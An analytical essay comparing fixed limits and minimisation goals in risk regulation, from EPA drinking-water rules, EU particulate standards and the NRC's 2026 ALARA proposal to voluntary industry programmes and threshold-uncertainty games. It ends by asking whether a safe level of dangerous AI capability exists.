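The EPA can also set a limit above the lowest feasible level if the last few reductions cost too much. For arsenic, its health goal was zero, and it found that water companies could feasibly reach 3 parts per billion. But in 2001 it set the limit at 10 because it judged that the benefits of going lower did not justify the cost.

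The EPA's health goal for lead is also zero, but the agency sets no limit at the tap. Most of the lead gets into the water from pipes and fittings, some of which belong to the customer, so the EPA requires particular treatments instead. It also sets an action level, and if more than a tenth of samples exceed it, the water company has to do more. The action level is 15 parts per billion and will fall to 10 in November 2027 under a rule issued in October 2024. The same rule gives most water companies ten years to replace their lead pipes, which may protect children more than either action level.

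### Fine particles: a limit and a falling average

The European Union combined limits and general reduction differently for PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that can reach deep into the lungs. According to its 2008 air quality directive, scientists had found no threshold below which the particles posed no risk, so the aim should be a general reduction in their levels in the air that most city residents breathe. The directive also set a limit to guarantee minimum protection everywhere.

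Suppose a million people in a city breathe air with 12 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre (µg/m³), and another 10,000 live along a busy road where the level is 26. If the limit is 25, the city can comply by cutting the level along the road by 1 µg/m³. The same cut everywhere else would help a million people and, if harm is proportional to exposure, prevent about a hundred times as much illness, but the limit gives the city no reason to make it. If the rule limited only the city's average, the city could comply while the air along the road got worse.

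The 2008 directive set a limit of 25 µg/m³ for the yearly average at any location, which countries had to meet by 2015. It also required each country to measure the average concentration at background sites in its towns and cities, away from busy roads and factories, and to cut that average by 2020. The size of the cut depended on the country's average in 2010. A country at 15 µg/m³ had to aim for a 15 per cent reduction, while one at 8.5 or below did not have to cut further. These cuts were targets to be met where possible, but a separate binding rule capped each country's average at 20.

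A new directive in 2024 lowers the limit to 10 µg/m³ in 2030 and makes the reduction in average exposure an obligation. The obligation compares each region's average with its average ten years earlier, and it lapses once the region reaches 5 µg/m³, the World Health Organization's guideline. The WHO does not claim that 5 µg/m³ is safe, so some harm probably remains when the obligation ends.

Unlike ALARP, this is a minimisation goal that an inspector can check just by comparing two measured averages. But a percentage cut ignores cost. A region that took all the cheap measures early may have to spend heavily on the next 10 per cent, while one that delayed can still make cheap reductions.

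### The Delaney Clause: zero as a limit

The Delaney Clause of 1958 made zero a legal limit by banning cancer-causing food additives at any dose. This was attractive compared with the zero goal for PFOA because companies could not argue about low doses or hire economists to argue that an additive's benefits justified a few cancers. Lobbying officials was also pointless, since they had no discretion.

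In practice, zero meant any amount too small for chemists to detect. When laboratories could detect one part in a million, a food with one part in a billion of a carcinogen passed the test. Better instruments made the same food illegal, although legislators had not changed the law and the food was no riskier to eat.

Officials looked for a way to ignore trivial risks. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to allow a dye called Orange No. 17 in cosmetics, although a matching 1960 clause on colourings applied to it. The agency estimated the dye's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that Congress had allowed no exceptions, however small the risk.

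The clause caused a more serious problem with pesticides. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee pointed out that it could block a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. After another court ruled in 1992 that the EPA must apply the clause strictly to pesticide residues in processed food, Congress exempted those residues. Since 1996 the standard for them has been "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

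The rest of the law still applies. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because high doses had caused tumours in male rats. The agency added that the mechanism was specific to rats and that it had no evidence the dye caused cancer in people. Under a ban based on hazard alone, it could not take that information into account. Such a rule is workable for a dye, which shoppers can easily do without, but would have been very burdensome for radiation or lead, which nobody can eliminate completely.

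### Prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman's paper "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) helps to explain why different hazards suit different rules. He asked whether a regulator who doesn't know firms' costs exactly should fix the amount they produce or fix a price and let them choose the amount. A limit fixes a quantity, while ALARA and ALARP act more like a price, because they require the operator to keep reducing risk until the next reduction costs more than a certain amount per life saved.

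Suppose two factories emit the same harmful gas, and each unit they remove prevents £10,000 of harm. At the first, removing one unit costs £1,000, the next £2,000, and so on. At the second, the costs are £2,000, £4,000 and so on. The regulator doesn't know which factory is which. If she charges £10,000 for each unit emitted, the first factory removes ten units and the second removes five, which is the right amount for each. If she instead orders each to remove seven, the first skips three reductions that would have cost £8,000, £9,000 and £10,000, and the second makes two extra ones that cost £12,000 and £14,000. The order therefore wastes £9,000 compared with the charge.

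Now suppose that a disaster will happen unless the factories remove at least 14 units between them. The order to remove seven each is certain to prevent it. The price also prevents it with these two factories, but if both had the higher costs, they would remove only ten units and the disaster would happen.

Weitzman put the comparison into a formula. In simplified notation, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

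Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about costs, c is how steeply the cost of each further reduction rises, and b is how steeply its benefit falls. A price is better if c is larger than b, and a quantity is better if b is larger. More uncertainty about costs makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better.

If harm is proportional to dose, as radiation protection assumes for cancer, b is zero and a price works better than a limit. If harm begins suddenly near a known level, as it roughly does with radiation injuries to skin and other tissue, b is very large near that level and a limit works better. The NRC uses fixed limits to prevent those injuries.

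The formula is limited because it uses straight lines for costs and benefits and assumes that firms respond to the price. Firms respond to a pollution tax because they pay for every unit they emit, but under ALARP they pay nothing for the risk that remains. A firm therefore gains by overstating the cost of a safety measure, and the inspector needs to know enough to catch it. Weitzman's case for prices is that they spare the regulator from having to know each firm's costs, which ALARP only partly does.

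The amount an employer must spend on safety also depends on the value the regulator assigns to a life. With the HSE's value of £1.34 million and a factor of 3 for gross disproportion, a British employer would have to spend about £4 million to prevent one death. That is well below the NRC's $10.4 million, even though Britain's gross disproportion test sounds more generous to workers than the NRC's even balance. The HSE's figure is in older prices, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

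Regulators often don't know how large b is, because they don't know the shape of the dose-response curve. In 1976 the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed that a mixture of permits and charges can do better than either alone, since each protects against a different mistake. Combining a dose limit with ALARA follows similar logic. The limit guards against harm that rises faster than expected, and ALARA requires cheap reductions below the limit.

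### The American challenge to ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it, on the grounds that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results" (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The order criticised, among other things, the requirement that nuclear plants protect people from doses below natural background levels. The NRC was to consider "determinate" limits instead, meaning fixed levels with no duty to reduce doses further, and to finish its new rules by 23 November 2026.

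The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, 2026). The proposal would delete ALARA from the regulations but keep the linear model, because the NRC found no alternative with enough scientific support. The NRC also rejected basing the whole system on determinate limits. One review it cited concluded that if a threshold for cancer exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, so the NRC could not truthfully have called the yearly worker limit of 50 mSv a safe level.

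In place of ALARA, the NRC proposed a "graded approach", a series of triggers below the limits:

| Expected yearly dose | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | Give the worker radiation training |
| Worker, above 5 mSv | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Worker, 50 mSv | Stay below this limit, unless a special procedure applies |
| Member of the public, 0.25 mSv or more | Compare the cost and benefit of reducing the dose |
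| Member of the public, 1 mSv | Stay below this limit, unless the NRC approves a higher one |

The duties to train and monitor workers already exist. Guidance would list comparing costs and benefits, at $5,200 per person-rem, as one acceptable way to comply. The proposal therefore keeps part of the minimisation goal, with an explicit stopping point, but drops it for public doses below 0.25 mSv. At 5 per cent per sievert, a dose of 0.25 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 80,000 for each year of exposure, more than ten times the level that the HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

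The NRC would also raise its benchmark for public doses from radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) described this as an increase in dose limits. But according to ASNT (2026), a society for industrial testing, David Garmon of the NRC's staff called the new figure a threshold for reporting emissions. He said an operator who exceeded it would have to report to the NRC each year and consider affordable ways to get back below it, but could propose a higher figure if those cost too much.

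Senator Patty Murray asked for more time for public comment on the radiation rule, but the NRC's chairman, Nieh (2026), told her in a letter on 21 August that 45 days was enough. The rule was still a proposal when comments closed ten days later, and could take effect early in 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Other work under the order moved faster. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a final rule on licensing hearings appeared on 3 November 2026.

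The NRC's main argument is that ALARA is no longer applied reasonably, because operators and inspectors have come to expect every available reduction, whatever the cost, even when doses are already tiny. Zhang reports that the American Nuclear Society had also complained that a process for balancing costs and benefits had turned into dose minimisation. If that makes nuclear power too expensive to build, people may be harmed more by the alternatives than they would have been by the radiation.

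Ho Nieh also compared ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, which would leave drivers unsure whether to go 50 or 25. Many American states do have two such rules, which weakens his comparison. California, for example, sets maximum speeds and also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, so a driver doing 55 in thick fog can be at fault. But Nieh is right that a designer choosing the thickness of a wall needs a firmer answer than a driver does.

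In 2021 the NRC defended ALARA against petitions to abolish it, explaining that operators need only take reasonable measures and do not have to reach the lowest possible dose. It still describes the rule that way, but now says that practice has drifted from it. It cites as evidence that operators generally spend more to avoid each unit of dose than the NRC's own dollar value for that unit would justify. Pressure from inspectors could explain this, but operators may also have their own reasons. The NRC pointed out in WTOP's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) that staff need extra surveys and tighter access controls to work in areas with more radiation.

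The savings the NRC estimates are also small, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA has held back nuclear power. The larger benefit would have to come from new reactors, which Nieh expects companies to design faster under clearer rules. The NRC could not quantify every benefit.

Critics say the change has no scientific basis, since the NRC has kept the model ALARA is based on. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Texas Public Radio that companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) writes that people who live near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, thought ALARA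 was a fair idea but supported removing it because people disagree about what is reasonable.

The industry replies that doses will stay low anyway. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told WTOP that companies would not "let everything run up to the limits". This is plausible for existing plants, because they already have their shielding and procedures, and the NRC would not require them to change anything. The claim is harder to support for new plants, because designers decide how much shielding to build before anyone has received a dose, and building less saves money immediately. Low doses at plants designed under ALARA are therefore weak evidence that doses would stay low at plants designed without it.

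## Does voluntary reduction achieve as much as a fixed limit?

The nuclear industry claims that radiation doses will stay low without ALARA, which assumes that companies will keep them low voluntarily. Other industries provide some evidence on whether voluntary reduction works, because governments have asked companies to cut trans fat, salt and toxic emissions without requiring them to. The results range from no measurable effect to a complete phase-out.

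### Trans fat in Denmark and elsewhere

Food companies make industrial trans fat by partly hydrogenating vegetable oil. It is cheap and extends food's shelf life, but it raises the risk of heart disease. In 2003 Denmark became the first country to limit it, to 2 grams per 100 grams of fat, according to *Current Insights into Industrial Trans Fatty Acids Legal Frameworks and Health Challenges*. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a modelling study for England, reports that Danes' intake of industrial trans fat then fell to practically zero. Austria and Switzerland introduced bans in 2009, Iceland in 2010, and Hungary and Norway in 2014. The European Commission adopted the 2-gram limit for the whole EU in 2019.

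The Netherlands relied on its food companies, which began to reformulate margarine voluntarily as early as 1995. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, a review of food policies, cites a before-and-after study in which trans fat fell from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent of the energy in the Dutch diet. Some of the remaining trans fat comes naturally from cattle and sheep, so companies cannot remove it by changing recipes. In the English study, this natural part is 0.4 per cent of energy. If the Dutch figure is similar, voluntary action removed about a third of the trans fat that companies could have removed, while the Danish limit removed nearly all of Denmark's.

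Australian companies voluntarily reduced trans fat in their food in 2007, with a similar result. *Trans Fat Intake and Its Dietary Sources in General Populations Worldwide* lists two estimates that apply food measurements from before and after that year to the same 1995 diet survey, so the difference between them reflects changes in the food, not in what people chose to eat. Total intake fell from 1.5 to 1.3 grams a day. Intake of industrial trans fat fell by about a fifth, from 0.74 to 0.59 grams, and a new survey in 2011–12 again put it at 0.59.

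These figures favour the legal limit, but Denmark made most of its progress before the limit existed. Danes ate 4.5 grams of trans fat a day in 1976 and 1.5 grams in 1995, eight years before the law. *Smorgasbord or symphony?*, a survey of nutrition policy in 30 European countries, describes a decade of growing public and political pressure in Denmark, during which companies gradually reformulated their products. In Belgium, intake fell from 1.9 to 0.9 grams a day between 2004 and 2014–15, before the EU adopted its limit.

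The Danish law therefore probably caused the last third of the fall in trans fat. Voluntary programmes elsewhere tended not to achieve that part because, unlike a law, they don't cover companies that would never volunteer. By 2003 the industry also knew how to make food without trans fat, which must have made the limit easier to pass and to obey.

The Danish limit was also legally binding, while the Dutch minimisation goal was voluntary, so comparing them can't show whether limits work better than minimisation goals.

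### Salt in British food

Britain set numerical targets for salt, but companies did not have to meet them. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA) aimed to cut the average person's intake from 9.5 to 6 grams a day by 2010. In 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food, as *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* recounts. The agency tracked salt levels in products, tested people's urine to check whether they were eating less salt, and ran a public education campaign.

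Between 2004 and 2011 the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57 per cent and in sweet biscuits by 25 per cent, but people's total intake fell more slowly. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) estimated from urine samples that daily intake fell by 0.175 grams each year between 2003 and 2007. At that rate, getting from 9.5 grams to 6 would take 20 years instead of seven.

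Sodium intake fell by a further 16 per cent between 2008–09 and 2016–17, according to food diaries analysed in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*. Nearly 90 per cent of the fall in the saltiness of people's diets came from changes to the food itself, and the rest came from changes in what people chose to eat. The scheme is still voluntary and now has targets for 108 categories of food (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*).

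The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody knows how much salt people in Britain would have eaten without the programme. *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* notes that sales of table salt had begun to fall by the mid-1970s. It also describes an earlier attempt in the 1990s, when the government recommended cutting salt in manufactured foods, then backed down and disbanded its task force after industry representatives objected. The programme that began in 2003 may have lasted because it had an agency that published targets and kept measuring.

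### How researchers isolate a programme's effect

Suppose companies that join a voluntary programme cut their emissions by 40 per cent in five years, while similar companies outside it cut theirs by 25 per cent. At most 15 percentage points of the members' cut are due to joining. If the members were already cutting emissions faster than the others before the programme began, by 10 points every five years, that maximum falls to 5 points.

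Even those 5 points could reflect which companies joined. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment has good reason to join and take credit for the reduction, and one with a bad record may join to improve its image. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size, industry and past emissions. They can also compare each company with itself before and after it joined, which removes the effect of any differences between companies that stay the same over time.

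The threat of regulation is harder to account for because it affects companies inside and outside the programme. If fear of a new law makes every company cut emissions by 20 per cent, comparing members with non-members will show no effect. The programme may have achieved nothing, or it may have been how the government made the threat. Either way, the cuts would be poor evidence of what companies would do without the threat.

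### The 33/50 programme

These problems explain much of the argument over 33/50, a programme the EPA ran from 1991 to 1995. Companies pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. More than 1,200 joined, according to Innes and Sam (2008). Large manufacturers had to report their emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they joined, so researchers could compare participants with non-participants.

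Releases of the chemicals fell, but the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began, so companies could count cuts they had already made. Companies also had other reasons to cut releases, since the register had brought some of them bad publicity and stricter federal standards were coming for some of the chemicals.

Studies that classified whole companies as members or non-members reached mixed conclusions about whether the programme had caused the fall in releases. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, looked at individual plants instead. Participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than others between 1988 and 1995, but the estimated effect was smaller when Bi and Khanna classified membership by company.

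An example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose a company has ten plants of equal size and enrols three in the programme. Those three cut releases by 50 per cent, while the other seven cut them by 20 per cent, as do plants at companies outside the programme. The company's total falls by 29 per cent. A researcher who counts the whole company as a member would find that it cut releases by 9 percentage points more than non-members, although the enrolled plants cut theirs by 30 points more.

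Plant-level data can overstate the effect of 33/50, because a company may enrol the plants where it already plans to make cuts. The evidence suggests that the programme had some effect, but its size remains uncertain.

Innes and Sam found that regulators scrutinised participants less, and that companies joined partly because they expected this. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a more explicit bargain in Mexico, where companies that earn a "clean" certificate can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. Such rewards can make a voluntary programme work, but they also make it harder for the regulator to tell whether it is working.

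### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry ran its own voluntary programme in the same years. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole industry. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and one code required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much.

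King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether voluntary reduction worked, using emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and industry.

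Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their industries. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, this difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed members' improvement. They were more confident that it had not sped it up.

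The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier, or they may have had fewer cheap reductions left to make.

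The trade association had little power over members who did nothing. Companies assessed their own progress without any required outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The industry later changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

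Responsible Care and 33/50 come closer than the trans fat cases to a fair test of fixed targets against continual reduction, because both were voluntary, operated in the US in the early 1990s and concerned toxic emissions. 33/50, which set numerical targets against a fixed baseline, seems to have done better than Responsible Care, which asked for continual reduction. But the programmes also differed in who ran them. The EPA ran 33/50 and could reward companies with lighter scrutiny, an incentive that the trade association behind Responsible Care could not offer.

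### Phasing out PFOA

The most successful of these programmes concerned PFOA, the "forever chemical" for which the EPA later set a drinking water goal of zero. In January 2006 the agency asked eight large companies to meet two goals, listed in its *Fact Sheet*. The first was to cut their PFOA emissions, and the PFOA content of their products, by 95 per cent from 2000 levels by 2010, and the second was to work towards eliminating PFOA by 2015. Both goals also covered related chemicals that break down into PFOA or closely resemble it.

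The companies had to submit their figures for 2000 by October 2006 and then publish a progress report every year. The EPA (2006) explained at the launch that they also had to agree on laboratory methods, so that a 95 per cent reduction would mean the same at each company. ISHN's *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*, an interim report in the trade press, named four companies that had met the 2010 goal. According to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, the EPA concluded that all eight companies had met the programme's goals and stopped making the chemicals.

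It is hard to say how much of this the programme caused. The eight companies made or processed most of the PFOA and related chemicals, so there was no similar group outside the programme to compare them with. The baseline was six years old when the programme started, so companies got credit for cuts they had already made. The programme was formally voluntary, but companies were also under regulatory pressure. Since 2003 the EPA had been negotiating with companies for missing data on PFOA, partly through legally enforceable agreements.

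Another problem was that the companies' goals covered particular chemicals and not the harm their replacements might do. ISHN reports that companies had developed more than 150 replacements, some of which were other forever chemicals. A company could therefore meet its goal while the total risk fell by less than 95 per cent, or by an amount that nobody had measured.

### When voluntary programmes did well

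| Programme | Participants | What they promised | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 8 companies | 95% cut by 2010, elimination by 2015 | The EPA and the public, from yearly reports | Goals met |
| 33/50 | More than 1,200 companies | 50% cut by 1995 | Anyone, from a public register | Enrolled plants cut releases faster than others |
| UK salt | The food industry | Salt targets by type of food | The FSA, from products and urine tests | Gradual fall |
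| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies in the study | Better management and continual reduction | Members assessed themselves | No faster than non-members |

The clearest difference between the first three programmes and Responsible Care is that the first three had a measured baseline. The chemical companies' emissions were on the public register, but Responsible Care did not set targets against them, so a member could satisfy the pollution code by using less office paper. When there is a baseline, public reporting gives outsiders a reason to read the numbers and embarrass a company that falls behind.

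Having few participants probably helped with PFOA. When eight companies account for most of a chemical, it is easy to notice if one refuses to take part. But 33/50 seems to have had some effect with more than 1,200 companies, so having few participants may matter less when companies' releases are listed in a public register.

Part of the case for keeping a law in reserve comes from the American nuclear industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged it highly successful. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. The institute had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King argues more generally in Tuck School of Business'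 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on impartial compliance checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

Four or five programmes are too few to show how much each condition contributes. The availability of substitutes may matter just as much. Companies could replace PFOA and trans fat almost completely, but salt affects taste and people need some of it. Companies can keep a voluntary promise most easily when the reduction costs them little, and the programmes with the best results may simply have involved cheaper reductions.

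### A game with a catastrophe

Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a company fails to self-regulate, the consequences often fall on the whole industry rather than on that company. Each company is then tempted to leave the effort to others. This temptation matters most when everyone suffers a disaster unless the total effort reaches some level.

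The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in laboratory games about climate change. In an experiment published in 2012, they found that groups cooperated well even if they didn't know how large the loss from a catastrophe would be, as long as they knew how much effort would prevent it. When the required effort was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much of this uncertainty it takes for cooperation to collapse.

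Students played in groups of ten. Each received €31 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. The students first announced a non-binding target for the group and made non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then secretly chose how many chips to buy.

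Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each player buys 15, she spends €6, gets back €7.50 and ends with €32.50. If one player buys nothing, the group falls short with 135 chips and she ends with €22.75. Each player therefore has a strong selfish reason to buy her share, provided she trusts the others to buy theirs. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes this as the situation in which "nature herself enforces an agreement".

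Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. The group can be sure of safety only if everyone buys all 20 chips, which leaves each player with €30. But a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1. She loses the €0.05 it would have paid her and adds one percentage point to the chance of losing €15, which costs her €0.15 on average, so she comes out €0.80 ahead. All ten players bear these same losses, so her €1 saving costs the group €2.

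Every player can make the same calculation about every expensive chip. If they all act on it, only the 100 cheap chips remain, catastrophe is certain, and even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than it returns. Players who think only of themselves therefore contribute nothing, even if they all agree that the danger is real and know exactly how bad the catastrophe would be, because any single chip is unlikely to be the one that prevents it.

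More generally, a selfish player will buy her last expensive chip only if

X/R + b ≥ c

where X is the loss from catastrophe, R is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, b is what a chip pays its buyer and c is its price. With X = €15, b = €0.05 and c = €1, cooperation can hold only if R is no more than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges on either side of that line, with ten groups for each:

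| Threshold, in chips | Value of the last €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

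The expected threshold was 150 in every version, but a slightly wider range of possible thresholds was enough to make players fail instead of succeed. Players mostly used pledges to signal what they would do when the range was narrow, but mainly to persuade others to give more when it was wide.

An uncertain threshold still produced more effort than no threshold. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports that groups facing only gradual harm bought 49 chips on average. Groups facing a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips bought 77, although they had pledged about 160. The 28 extra chips help if harm rises steadily, but they achieve almost nothing if the danger lies at a threshold, because 77 is below even the lowest possible threshold.

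### Warnings, reviews and what the games leave out

These games lasted one round, so nobody could respond to what others had done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a version with ten rounds. Groups of six had to pay enough into a shared account to reach a threshold or lose 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range received a warning that narrowed it.

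| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference between three successes and seven was not statistically significant. Only two of the groups that received the warning reached $132, or $22 per player, the total that guaranteed safety. Better information helps, but it has to be very precise, and even then players tend to contribute less than the safest amount.

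Reviewing one another's pledges may not help much either. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, found that a review process was more likely to change players' proposals and pledges than their contributions. Interim targets look somewhat more promising. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a known threshold, in which a target halfway through modestly increased the chance of reaching the final one. The PFOA programme had an interim target in 2010.

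The games leave out much of what made the real programmes work. They have no regulator that could step in, and no company can sell a cleaner product. Players have equal resources and suffer equally from a catastrophe, while real companies differ in both. Players also know the odds, because a computer picks the threshold from a range in which every value is equally likely. In real cases, both the threshold and the odds are usually unknown. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found groups did worse when the odds were unknown, while others found no significant difference.

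No one has run these experiments with AI companies, so applying the results to them is an inference. AI development does resemble the games in some ways. Nobody knows what level of capability would make a catastrophe likely, and a company that holds back bears the losses itself while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. If that describes the industry well, companies could sincerely agree about the danger and still do too little. But a few large companies that watch each other for years may cooperate better than students who meet once. A single reckless developer might also cause a disaster however careful the rest were, whereas in the games one player's extra chips can make up for another's missing ones.

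A binding rule would change the players' incentives even if the threshold stayed uncertain. In the game with a threshold range of 100 to 200, a player who buys all 20 chips spends €11 and gets €1 back. A fine of slightly more than €10 for buying fewer would therefore make 20 chips her best choice, whatever the others did. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this rule, but its effect follows from their payoffs. Whoever set the fine would have to decide how many chips to require and be able to count them, but would not have to know the threshold.

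## Is there a safe level of a dangerous AI capability?

Nobody can look for a safe level of a dangerous capability without first deciding what to measure. A radiation dose depends on the strength of the source, the time a person spends near it and the shielding in between, but physicists can combine all of these into one figure in sieverts. AI has no such unit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, point out that risk depends on who has access to a model and how companies deploy it, as well as on the model itself. At least four things could count towards the dose:

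- what the model can do
- how much of a task it can do without a person's help
- how many people can use it, and who they are
- how well safeguards stop harmful uses

Even a model's capability depends on how long it is allowed to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, estimates the length of hacking task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per task. Without that cap, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate an estimate. The same model is therefore more dangerous when used by someone who can afford to run it for longer.

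Access to a dangerous capability can also grow without any decision by its developer, because other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models trail the best closed models by about seven months in AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it comes from few scenarios. If the lag stays that short, a developer's restrictions limit the public's exposure to the capability for less than a year.

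### A harmful project with ten steps

Suppose a harmful project has ten necessary steps, and someone using an AI system has the same chance, p, of succeeding at each. If success at one step doesn't change the odds at the others, the chance of completing the project is p¹⁰.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the project | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
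| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 165 |
| 70% | 3% | 35 |
| 80% | 11% | 9 |
| 90% | 35% | 3 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.7 |

Raising p from 70 to 80 per cent adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of completing the project, and raising it from 80 to 90 adds 24. Steady progress at each step therefore makes the whole project much more dangerous, but the danger doesn't begin at any particular row. A regulator who set the limit at 80 per cent would allow a model at 79 per cent, which gives the project a 9.5 per cent chance of success instead of 10.7.

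The same arithmetic can also limit how much AI helps. If nine steps are certain to succeed and the tenth has a 5 per cent chance, the whole project has a 5 per cent chance. Better advice on the first nine steps does not raise it.

The steps of a real project are rarely independent, partly because some groups are more skilled than others. Suppose half the groups that attempt the project have a 95 per cent chance at each step and the other half have a 45 per cent chance. The average chance at the first step is still 70 per cent, but about 30 per cent of the groups finish the project instead of 3 per cent, because a group that is good at one step is good at the rest.

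People can also try again or take a different route. A second try at each step, with the same 70 per cent chance of success, raises the chance of passing a step to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) and the chance of finishing the project to 39 per cent. Success is less likely if the model repeats a wrong instruction on the second try, as it may, or if a failed attempt uses up scarce materials or attracts the police.

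All these corrections change the numbers, but the curve stays smooth. It would have a natural dividing point only if some step were impossible below a certain level of capability and easy above it.

### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into an estimate of harm that could be compared across companies. For each type of attack, they calculate

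expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm done by each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it.

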